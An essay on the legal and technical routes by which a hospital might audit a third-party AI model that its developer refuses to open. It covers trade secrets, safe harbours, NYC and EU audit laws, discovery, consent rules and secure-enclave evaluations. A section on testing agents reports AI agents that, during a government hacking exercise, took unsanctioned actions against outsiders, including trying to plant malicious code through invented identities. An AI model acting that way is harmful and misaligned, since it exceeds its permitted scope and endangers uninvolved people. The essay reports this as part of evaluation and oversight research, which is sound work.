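The number of questions an auditor asks can matter too. *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), an Eleventh Circuit case, concerned a database of life insurance quotes. Anyone could get a quote from a public website, but the defendants, who competed with Compulife, used a program to collect more than 43 million. The court held that the database could still be a trade secret, and that taking so much of it by machine could be improper even though each quote was public. Five thousand letters reveal very little of a language model. An auditor that sent tens of millions, and recorded enough replies to train a copy, would be closer to the position of the defendants in *Compulife*.

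The law is strictest when someone breaks a duty of confidence. If a host's contract requires it to keep the weights secret, and it saves the model's internal values for the auditor without the developer's agreement, the host has probably disclosed a trade secret. The auditor may also be liable, because it knows who owns the model and has good reason to suspect that the host promised confidentiality. A court can order both to stop, award the developer its losses or the other side's gains, and add up to twice that amount if the conduct was wilful and malicious.

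The statute protects an individual from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. A doctor who found evidence of unlawful discrimination in the developer's confidential papers could take it to a regulator on those terms, but could not post it online.

### When Facebook shut out New York University

One dispute about advertising was similar to the hospital's problem. In 2020 Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University started the Ad Observatory to study political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension called Ad Observer. It copied the advertisements Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one, and sent both to the researchers.

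Facebook wrote to the researchers in October 2020, telling them to stop and to delete the data. It said the extension broke its rules against automated collection and threatened people's privacy. Every volunteer had consented, but Facebook objected that the extension also collected information about advertisers, who had not consented. The researchers replied that the extension gathered only what advertisers had already chosen to show the public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about friends.

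In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which cut the researchers off from its archive of political advertisements and from another research tool. It did not remove the extension from the volunteers' browsers. Facebook cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The Commission's acting head of consumer protection answered publicly that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

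Facebook never sued, and a hacking claim would be weak today. The volunteers ran the extension on their own computers, like Comet's users, and it only copied what Facebook had already sent them. A California trial court had refused to treat a similar extension, made by BrandTotal, as accessing Facebook's servers. But the researchers also depended on Facebook for other access, which it could take away. Similarly, an auditor that criticises a developer may need an account with that developer to work for its next client.

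### Promises not to sue or suspend

A safe harbour is a promise that people who follow certain rules will not face legal action. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University asked Facebook to add one to its terms for journalists and academics. The institute later represented the New York University researchers and joined the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which supported Perplexity against Amazon.

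Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues made a similar proposal for AI in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked developers for a legal commitment not to sue over good-faith research that followed established rules for reporting flaws, and a technical commitment not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. They also suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers in advance, and that anyone suspended should be able to appeal, because a developer can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal who sends the same dangerous prompt.

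The technical promise would help the hospital more, since suspensions are common and lawsuits are almost unknown. It is also harder for a developer to keep, because automated systems close many accounts before a person reviews them.

Developers' offers to outside researchers mostly cover security. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised not to take legal action against people who report security flaws under their rules, though Longpre and colleagues noted that Anthropic kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. In 2025 Anthropic also offered selected researchers up to $25,000 for finding a general method of defeating one of its safeguards. Neither kind of offer clearly covers a hospital's study of whether a model treats ethnic groups equally. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding flaws, published a broader safe harbour for AI research, but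 it protects researchers only from companies that adopt it.

Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but that policy concerns security flaws and doesn't prevent a company from suing. In 2024 researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the law against breaking digital locks so that they could test AI systems for bias and other problems. The Office refused, partly because the obstacles they described, such as losing their accounts, came from the companies' control of their own services and not from that law.

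## Which laws open a model without the developer's agreement?

Safe harbours depend on the developer's goodwill, but some laws apply without it. Some require deployers to have their tools audited, and others require developers to give a regulator or an auditor access. Courts can also order companies to produce evidence for a lawsuit. Whether the hospital can use any of these depends on whom each law obliges and for what purpose.

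### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City makes the deployer responsible for the audit. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may not use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. These rules apply even if another company built the tool. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the developer or have a financial interest in either.

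The auditor can work from records of people the tool has already assessed, without opening or querying the model. For each group, the auditor calculates the share of people the tool selected and divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. The city calls the result an impact ratio. In an example in the city's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of unequal impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a lower figure and keep using the tool.

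In the same example, the employer asks the developer for an audit, and the developer gives the auditor records from several employers. The law doesn't oblige the developer to help. If it refuses, the employer may be able to use its own hiring records. Otherwise the employer must stop using the tool or face fines of up to $1,500 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. The developer can object, but it may lose its customers in the city. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers must "ensure a bias audit was done", and the rules let several employers rely on the same audit.

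If the hospital were in New York and used its model to sort nurses' job applications, the law there would probably require a yearly audit, but that law doesn't cover sorting patients.

### How well the New York law has worked

Few employers have published audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for more than a year and found 116, all from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

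The others may not have broken the law, because it applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. As a result, an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one, a problem Wright and colleagues identified in *Null Compliance* (2024).

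The published audits are also hard to rely on. Gerchick and colleagues found that many records lacked the applicant's race or sex, which can hide a gap between groups. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 42 of 100 Black applicants, so the ratio of selection rates is 0.84. If the tool also rejected another 20 Black applicants who didn't state their race, the true ratio is 0.70. Combining several employers' records can also hide a problem at one of them. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass a bias audit and still discriminate by race.

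DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025. The city had reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, three quarters never reached the right department. The department has agreed to most of the changes the Comptroller recommended, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect the department to enforce more aggressively in general.

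### Banks and their technology suppliers

Financial firms in the EU have stronger rights. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms that use outside technology services. If a service supports a critical or important function, the firm has to secure audit rights in its contract. According to *Preamble 71 To 80, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, these rights should let the firm, or a third party it appoints, access, inspect and audit the supplier and take copies. The supplier should cooperate fully, and the firm's regulator should be able to inspect the supplier too.

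A bank that doubted its fraud-detection model could therefore send in an auditor of its choice. A developer can refuse to sign such a contract, but the bank then can't lawfully use the developer's model for a critical function. After signing, the developer has few grounds to object. Article 30 of the act lets the parties agree on another form of assurance if an audit would affect the developer's other customers.

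It is less clear how deep the audit can go. DORA is about whether the supplier performs reliably and doesn't mention model weights. A bank could reasonably ask for security records and test results, but would find it harder to argue that it must inspect the weights to monitor a service. If the bank rents the model through a cloud host, its contract is with the host, which may not be able to open the model either.

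Suppliers may also say that another law forbids them to grant access. *DORA 134* (2024), a question submitted to EIOPA, the EU's insurance regulator, claims that Finnish telecom companies cannot agree to customers' demands because of Finland's communications law. The question is listed as rejected, so the page has no answer on which law prevails.

DORA also limits the damage a developer can do by closing a customer's account. Contracts should provide a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running, and firms need an exit plan. The AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, says the plan must cover the possibility that the supplier ends the agreement early. The hospital would have to negotiate such protection itself.

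### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act places duties directly on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission demand a developer's technical documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. If that information isn't enough, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets officials or independent experts evaluate the model itself. The Commission can also order an evaluation to investigate risks serious enough to matter across the EU. This power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats access to the model, including its source code, as the most significant part of this power. A developer that refuses can be fined up to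 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state during use. Evaluators can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

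The developer has few grounds to object. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the developer can ask for more time or question whether an expert is independent. The Commission judges independence partly by any contracts between the expert and the developer over at least the previous 12 months, so a recent agreement to work with the developer could count against an evaluator. The developer can challenge the demand in the EU courts, but filing a case doesn't by itself suspend it.

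Only the Commission can start an evaluation, and it sends its demand to the developer. On Amazon Bedrock, the developer can't enter the account that holds the deployed copy. The developer could give the evaluators access to its own original, but would need AWS's help if they wanted to examine the copy customers use.

A company that builds a general-purpose model into its own system can complain to the Commission, and a European hospital that designed its own triage system might qualify. But the Commission decides whether to pursue the complaint. It would check whether the developer had met its duties under the act, and the answer may not explain why one hospital's patients wait longer.

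### Annual audits in Illinois

From 1 January 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large developers to open their records every year to an independent auditor they choose themselves. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that similar laws in California and New York don't require such an audit.

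The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the statute, which mainly requires it to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for that job, including unredacted versions of the safety documents the developer publishes, but doesn't have to test a model. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as a cyberattack by a model acting without human supervision. The hospital's complaint about unequal waiting times doesn't concern a risk of this kind.

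A developer can't lawfully refuse the audit, but it can require the auditor to read documents on its premises, forbid notes and copies, and redact the report before publishing it. The state has a right only to a redacted version. The developer can't make the fee depend on the findings, though an auditor may still want to be hired again the next year. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The first-time maximum is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company the act covers. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

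Congress may eventually require something similar. DLA Piper (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft by two members of Congress. Under the draft, the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, but the developers would still hire them.

### What a court can make a deployer produce

A lawsuit can give a private person access that these statutes don't. Through discovery, each side in a US federal lawsuit can require the other to produce relevant documents, data and objects in its "possession, custody, or control" for inspection, copying or testing. For example, a patient whose letter the model marked routine could use discovery in a discrimination suit against the hospital.

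The hospital would have to produce the relevant letters and marks, its instructions to the model and probably its contract, with safeguards for other patients' privacy. The hospital doesn't possess the weights, so the patient would have to show that the hospital controls them. Courts disagree about what control means. In *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that an American accounting firm did not have to produce papers held by a Swiss firm in the same international network, because the American firm had no legal right to demand them. Courts in the Second Circuit ask whether a party has the practical ability to get the material. The hospital wouldn't control the weights under either test, because its contract gives it no right to them and the developer would refuse to send them.

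But the hospital controls its own account. A judge could plausibly order it to run the patient's paired letters through the model and hand over the replies, since the federal rules mention testing as well as copying. The hospital might object that parties don't have to create new evidence for each other.

If the hospital ran the model on its own premises, it would possess the weights, and a secrecy clause in the licence would not normally excuse it from producing them. The developer could ask the judge to limit who saw the files. If the developer had encrypted the files, the hospital could produce only an unreadable copy.

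The patient could also subpoena the host, which has custody of the weights. Custody is enough for a subpoena, but probably not for consent under *Matlock*. The developer could still ask the court to block a subpoena that would expose its trade secrets. The host might also cite the Stored Communications Act, which generally stops online services from giving the contents of customers' communications to private litigants, though a court might not regard weights as communications.

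A subpoena can also go to the developer, but courts protect companies outside a lawsuit more than the parties to it. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, point out that this extra protection applies when an organisation buys its AI instead of building it. They add that claimants must explain why they need to see inside a system, and often can't do so without evidence from inside it.

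### A murder case and a DNA program

Corey Pickett's lawyers got around that problem by using evidence about a different program. New Jersey prosecutors had charged Pickett with murder and relied on TrueAllele, software that calculates how strongly a mixture of several people's DNA points to one person. Its developer was not a party to the case and regarded the source code as a trade secret. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court held that the defence should get the code under a protective order, which limits who may see it and how they may use it.

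The lawyers had pointed to FST, a program based on the same method. A federal judge had ordered the disclosure of FST's code, and reviewers discovered that it left out some of the less informative data. FST's documentation hadn't mentioned this omission, which could overstate the evidence of guilt. The New Jersey court also noted that TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies that supported it. In *Chubbs* (2015), a California appeals court had refused to order disclosure because it found studies and testimony largely from Perlin sufficient.

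*Pickett* is an exception. Cen and colleagues found that courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of 24 disputes over TrueAllele's source code. *Pickett* was also a criminal case, in which the prosecution wanted to use the software's results and the court could insist that the defence be able to check them. The patient would have a similar argument only if the hospital defended itself with the developer's fairness studies.

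### A proposed test for access

Cen and colleagues propose a test for judges. The judge first asks whether the patient can already prove her case with the evidence she has, and whether she could prove it with everything the other side has. If she doesn't need more access, or more access wouldn't help, the request fails. Otherwise the judge identifies the minimum access needed to reproduce the facts behind the claim, and allows the request if:

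benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access ÷ risk of minimum access

The benefit is what the patient would have to spend to get equivalent access another way. The risk is the amount the developer could lose multiplied by the probability of losing it. Suppose sending questions is worth $50,000 to the patient and carries a risk of $5,000, a ratio of 10. A copy of the weights might be worth $500,000 to her, but a 1% chance of leaking a $1 billion secret would make the risk $10 million and the ratio only 0.05. On these invented figures, she could question the model but not copy it. A real judge would have to rely heavily on the developer to estimate the risk.

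Cen and colleagues suggest that the minimum access needed for a claim about biased hiring might be the ability to query the model, the employer's instructions to it and perhaps a sample of applications. The hospital could supply the equivalent of all three through its own account and records. The patient could then show that a gap exists without the developer's help, though she might still need the developer's documents to prove what it knew.

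Even if a request passes, the company can offer another kind of access that serves the same purpose, or keep its secrets and let the court draw an unfavourable conclusion. The second option makes little sense when the developer is not a party to the lawsuit, because the hospital would bear the consequences and the developer would lose nothing in the case.

Access on the developer's own machines can also go wrong. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI provided two virtual machines on which the newspapers' lawyers could search its training data. The Times had spent more than 150 hours searching when the programs and results on one machine disappeared. The Times blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed improper use of the system.

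### A willing hospital without a lawsuit

The hospital wants an audit before any patient sues. It could get discovery by suing the developer, perhaps for breaking a promise about the model's accuracy, but only if it had a genuine claim. The case might take years, and a judge would probably restrict what the hospital could publish. The developer might replace the model in the meantime, so the hospital would also have to ask the court to order the developer to preserve the old version.

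The statutes don't fill this gap. New York City's law covers hiring, and DORA covers finance. The Commission and the Illinois auditor examine whether developers have met their own legal duties, and the hospital can't tell either of them what to investigate. None of these laws stops a developer from restricting testing in the hospital's contract or closing the hospital's account. A bank can tell a developer that EU law requires an audit clause, but the developer is free to refuse the hospital's request for one.

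## Where does the comparison with a shared home fail, and what would fit better?

A legislature, or an industry that agreed on standard terms, could give the hospital a right to an audit. Either would need a rule for when one company agrees to an audit and another refuses. *Matlock* and *Randolph* offer one, but White and Souter were thinking of people who live together, and some of their reasons are much weaker when companies share a model.

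### Contracts instead of custom

Souter relied on custom because housemates seldom write down rules about visitors, but companies usually put their rules about access in a contract. The developer and the hospital already have a contract, and they can add a rule about audits if they want one. On this view, nobody needs to guess what they would have expected.

The best reply is that the hospital hardly bargained. It accepted standard terms, and its patients, who have the most at stake, never agreed to them. Contracts also often don't mention audits, so someone has to decide whether testing is then allowed. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1989 that a default rule should sometimes go against the better-informed side, so that this side has to speak up to change it. Here the better-informed side is the developer. If testing were allowed by default, a developer that wanted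 to forbid it would have to say so in the contract, where hospitals could compare its terms with other suppliers' terms. Under the opposite default, most hospitals would find out that testing was forbidden only when they asked.

### Secrets that someone can copy

In *Randolph*, the home's special protection decided the dispute between two equal occupants. A developer that keeps outsiders away from its weights is protecting a product, though that interest is still serious. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the weights of leading models as a massive investment that may also have dangerous uses. Anyone who stole them could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

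But secrecy and domestic privacy need different protection. An officer who goes through a couple's bedroom has invaded their privacy even if he takes nothing and tells nobody. A developer loses little when an auditor learns one fact about a model, provided the auditor can't use it to rebuild the model. Conditions on the audit can therefore address much of the developer's objection, whereas Scott Randolph could protect his privacy only by keeping the police out.

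Conditions on an auditor's access have to work the first time because a leak of the model's weights may be impossible to reverse. After an unlawful search of a house, the officers leave and a court can exclude the evidence from the trial. But a court can't get back copies of the weights that nobody can find, and anyone who has a copy can make more. A mistaken refusal is easier to correct, since the auditor can usually return with a better request.

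This justifies caution about the weights, but it is a poor argument against 5,000 test letters, which don't reveal the weights. Delay can also do permanent harm. A patient who waits too long for a specialist may not recover, and the developer may withdraw the version of the model that marked the letter before anyone tests it.

### Other hospitals and their patients

Janet Randolph's consent affected her own household, but a developer may supply the same model to a thousand organisations, and what one of them reveals can affect the others. If all thousand held a copy of the weights and showed it to an auditor, and each audit had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Publishing test results can also do harm. If an auditor published a phrase that made the model mark any letter urgent, family doctors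 everywhere could add it to their letters to move their own patients up the queue.

The developer deals with all of these organisations, so it can plausibly claim to object on their behalf, though it is also the company they would be complaining about. The benefits of an audit spread as widely as the risks. If an audit costs $60,000 and saves each of 200 hospitals $2,000 in testing, it is worth $400,000 in total, but no hospital would pay for it just to save itself $2,000. When one hospital is willing to pay anyway, the others have reason to want rules that make that easy. As for the dangerous phrase, the auditor could give the developer time to fix the problem before publishing, as security researchers commonly do.

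Patients are like housemates whom nobody has asked for consent. The hospital holds their letters but can't release them freely, and the developer has even less right to. Under HIPAA, the US federal health-privacy rules, a hospital doesn't need each patient's consent to share records with a contractor that helps it check the quality of care, as long as a contract restricts what the contractor does with them. The hospital can share records more freely after it removes 18 kinds of identifying detail. But those include names and most of the postcode, which may be how the model infers ethnicity, so removing them could hide the problem the auditor is looking for. The auditor can avoid this difficulty by testing the model on invented letters.

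The comparison with a shared home still works fairly well for the patients' letters, which are like the son's locked footlocker in *Block*. Neither company's consent should be enough to open them.

### Looking for faults instead of crimes

The officers who searched Matlock's bedroom wanted evidence to convict him, whereas the hospital's auditor wants to find faults so that someone can fix them. This difference weakens the case for letting the developer refuse, especially when the people harmed by the faults cannot notice them.

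The developer can answer that the distinction may not last, because a patient's lawyer could use a finding of unequal treatment in a discrimination suit as soon as the auditor published it. A search for faults also has no natural limit, because almost any part of a model could contain one, whereas a warrant describes what officers may look for. An auditor can meet this objection by stating the question in advance, such as whether a patient's background affects the marks, and investigating only that.

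Unlike most police officers at a door, an auditor has test material to keep secret. A developer that sees the test letters can train its next version on them, deliberately or by accident, and the same test would then measure how well the model remembers the answers. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of roughly half of 31 models. If a rule requires the auditor to warn the developer, the warning shouldn't have to include the questions.

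### When a test reaches outsiders

Testing an AI agent can endanger third parties, whereas searching a house rarely endangers the neighbours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, discovered this risk in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise on simulated networks, which AISI ran 122 times with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking.

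In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

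The behaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI had no live monitoring designed for the exercise, and its security staff noticed only when an alert flagged unusual traffic leaving a test machine. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

Anthropic has reported four other incidents, all in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the open internet. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also carried out such unsanctioned attacks in simulations, and did so more often than the company's earlier models had.

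Consent from everyone who shared the models would not have protected the maintainer. AISI could switch off the filters because it was a trusted testing partner of the developers. The companies with a claim to the models had therefore already accepted this kind of test, but the people the agents approached had no say in it.

The hospital's model only marks letters, so a test letter can't harm anyone. If the hospital had connected the model to its booking system, a thousand invented patients could take up real appointments, and the auditor would have to test a disconnected copy. AISI is now tightening its controls on internet access and adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Any rule about audits would need to require safeguards like these as well as consent.

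### Four possible rules

The table applies four rules to the hospital's case, in which the hospital agrees to the audit and the developer refuses.

| Rule | Result for the hospital | Who gains most | Who can obstruct | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either company may consent | The audit goes ahead | The hospital and the auditor | Nobody by refusing, though the developer can close the account | One careless company exposes another's secrets |
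| Both companies must consent | No audit | The developer | Either company, even by staying silent | Serious faults remain hidden |
| The deployer may consent unless the developer objects and a neutral body upholds the objection | The audit goes ahead after a wait, perhaps with conditions | The hospital, if decisions are quick | The developer, by objecting every time | Delay, or a body that doesn't understand the technology |
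| Consent covers only what the deployer controls | The auditor gets the records and the model's replies, but no internals | The hospital gets a quick answer and the developer keeps its weights | The developer, by giving deployers less control | The auditor finds a gap but can't explain it |

In *Randolph*, the federal government urged the Supreme Court to let either occupant consent. That rule would be faster for the hospital, and an uncooperative supplier couldn't hide a fault by refusing. But the developer could also consent alone. If it ran its own service and had kept copies of the letters, it could let an evaluator read them even after the hospital had turned that evaluator away.

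Requiring both companies to consent prevents that, and the law of shared homes offers a precedent. When the Supreme Court decided *Randolph*, Washington State already required police to get consent from every occupant who was present, under *State v. Leach* (1989). That rule protected an occupant who was there and said nothing, whereas Scott Randolph had to object to be protected. Applied to models, the Washington rule would let a developer stop an audit by not answering an email, and a developer that suspected a fault would have the most reason to do so.

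Limiting consent to what the deployer controls is closest to how courts have treated passwords and locked boxes, and it requires no new institution. But the developer designs the service and so decides how much the hospital controls. The developer could stop offering separate logins or prevent customers from saving the replies. A legislature that chose this rule would have to guarantee deployers some minimum control, such as the right to keep their own logs and to send test inputs.

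### What the law on recording calls suggests

The two simplest consent rules are to require one person's consent or everyone's, and American law on recording phone calls includes both. Under the federal wiretap statute and most states' laws, one person on a call may record it without telling the others, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. About a dozen states, including California, generally require everyone's consent to record private calls.

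One-party consent is easy to defend because the person recording has already heard every word, so the recording only adds proof of what the others said. The hospital is in the same position when it keeps the model's replies and shows them to an auditor. But it has never seen the weights, so the comparison doesn't support giving an auditor access to them. The exception for wrongful purposes is also worth adopting, because the hospital's permission shouldn't protect an auditor whose real aim is to copy the model.

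In the stricter states, consent can be easy to get even though everyone must give it. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), California clients sued a brokerage whose Atlanta office had recorded their calls, as Georgia law allowed. California's Supreme Court held that California's law applied, although it spared the firm damages for past calls. The firm could comply by announcing the recording at the start of each call, since a client who then stayed on the line would have agreed to it.

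A hospital could try the same approach by telling every supplier, before signing a contract, that the hospital has outsiders test the models it uses. A developer that still took the contract would have agreed to the testing. But the developer can also refuse, and a hospital that loses access to its model is much worse off than a broker whose caller hangs up.

### Notice before the government releases a company's records

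US federal agencies already follow a procedure much like the rule with a neutral body. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask an agency for its records, which may contain a company's secrets. A 1987 executive order generally requires the agency to tell the company before releasing confidential commercial information and to allow a reasonable time for objections. If the agency rejects an objection, it must explain why in writing and tell the company the release date in advance. The company can then go to court, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979).

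Notice is particularly useful when whoever holds the records has little reason to fight their disclosure. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper wanted to know how much individual shops received in food-stamp payments. A judge ordered the Department of Agriculture to release the figures. The department decided not to appeal but alerted the retailers, and a trade association took over the case and won. A cloud host might be just as unwilling to pay for a long dispute over a developer's secrets.

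The neutral body would also need a standard for deciding which objections succeed. In *Argus Leader*, the Supreme Court held that commercial information can be confidential if its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner doesn't have to show that release would cause competitive harm. This standard would favor developers too much, because a company can keep almost anything private.

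The older approach, which *Argus Leader* displaced, would fit better. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, counted the harm a company would suffer if competitors used its information, but not the harm from embarrassing publicity. A neutral body that followed this approach would protect the weights, but would not stop an audit just because the developer feared a bad result.

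Suppose the developer had ten working days to object and the body had another twenty to decide. The hospital would wait at most six weeks, and the host could keep a copy of the current version in the meantime. If the developer didn't answer, the audit would go ahead. Someone other than the evaluator would have to rule on objections. Under the Freedom of Information Act, by contrast, the agency rules first and a court reviews its decision. A developer that objected to every request could still exhaust a small hospital, so the body might charge the developer for objections that failed.

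The body would have a weaker legal case if it ordered a host to write new software for the audit. Lu argues that forcing cloud companies to write decryption tools would probably violate the First Amendment as compelled speech. A host could make the same objection to writing software that saves a model's internal values.

### Tests that both sides approve

A developer's strongest objection to a white-box audit is that it exposes the weights. Confidential computing, which can lock a host out of a model, can also protect two organisations' secrets at the same time. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that previously either the evaluator had to hand over its test questions and risk the developer seeing them in advance, or the developer had to hand over its weights.

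In a jointly approved test, one side rents the protected hardware, but renting it gives that side no special power except to switch the machine off. Both sides check the attestation to confirm which software is running. The developer then uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, each with the code needed to run them. None of this code runs until both sides have approved it. The hardware then carries out the test and sends the result to the agreed recipients.

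The code may itself contain secrets, so either side can black out parts of it. Software in the machine then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

OpenMined, the non-profit that develops the software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, the partners used stand-ins for their real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset replaced confidential test questions. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and computing the result took only 71 seconds, so about 96% of the time went on people reaching agreement.

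OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial didn't protect both organisations' actual secrets. In a 2026 trial that did, Google DeepMind put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model whose weights it keeps secret, into protected hardware on Google's cloud. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, tested it on dangers such as weapons and self-harm, using questions that MLCommons, a benchmarking group, had held in reserve and never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a test with its own questions. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the replies.

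Trask and colleagues published no scores from the 2026 trial, so the trial is evidence that two organisations can run such a test, but not of how safe Gemini is. They also report some gaps in the protection. Part of Google's code relied on the company's own methods instead of public software, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code but agreed to go ahead. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI had to place extra trust in the company whose model it was testing. As in 2024, legal agreements and code review caused more delay than the computing.

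The hospital's auditor wants to look inside the model as well as question it. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial of such an inspection. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, recorded the internal values of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, using hardware protection from Tinfoil, the company that published the account. The protection slowed the recording by 33% to 38%, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use of a model.

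The recording method was slow. In a separate timing test, an unprotected run took 0.445 seconds, while a protected run that recorded internal values took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long. That slowdown would make a service with millions of users expensive to run, but it hardly matters for the 400 records in the hospital's audit.

Medical researchers have come closest to the hospital's situation. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a system that tests medical models on patients' data while hiding the data from the developer and the model's code from the hospital. Researchers already use it to check models that analyse brain tumours on MRI scans. In their work, one model was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% accurate at another, which shows why testing at several hospitals matters. The testing platform, MedPerf, existed before this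 protection was added. Dana-Farber, an American cancer institute, describes an earlier brain-tumour project that used MedPerf to compare 41 models across 32 sites on six continents.

Hardware protection can fail, which matters a great deal when a leak would be permanent. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a review of one such system that found 28 issues, eight of them serious enough that attackers could have bypassed the privacy protection. In one case, the system loaded some settings after the hardware had recorded which software was running, so a malicious insider could have used those settings to add harmful code without changing the attestation. A developer would be right to ask for such a review before putting its most valuable weights on someone else's machine.

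A jointly approved test still needs the developer's cooperation, so by itself it can't help a hospital whose developer refuses. It would be more useful alongside a neutral body. If the developer objected that an audit would expose its weights, the body could propose a protected test in which the auditor's classifier runs next to the model and only a score for each record comes out. If the developer refused that too, its main remaining objection would be that the auditor might interpret the results unfairly. The body could address much of that concern by letting the developer comment on the draft before publication.
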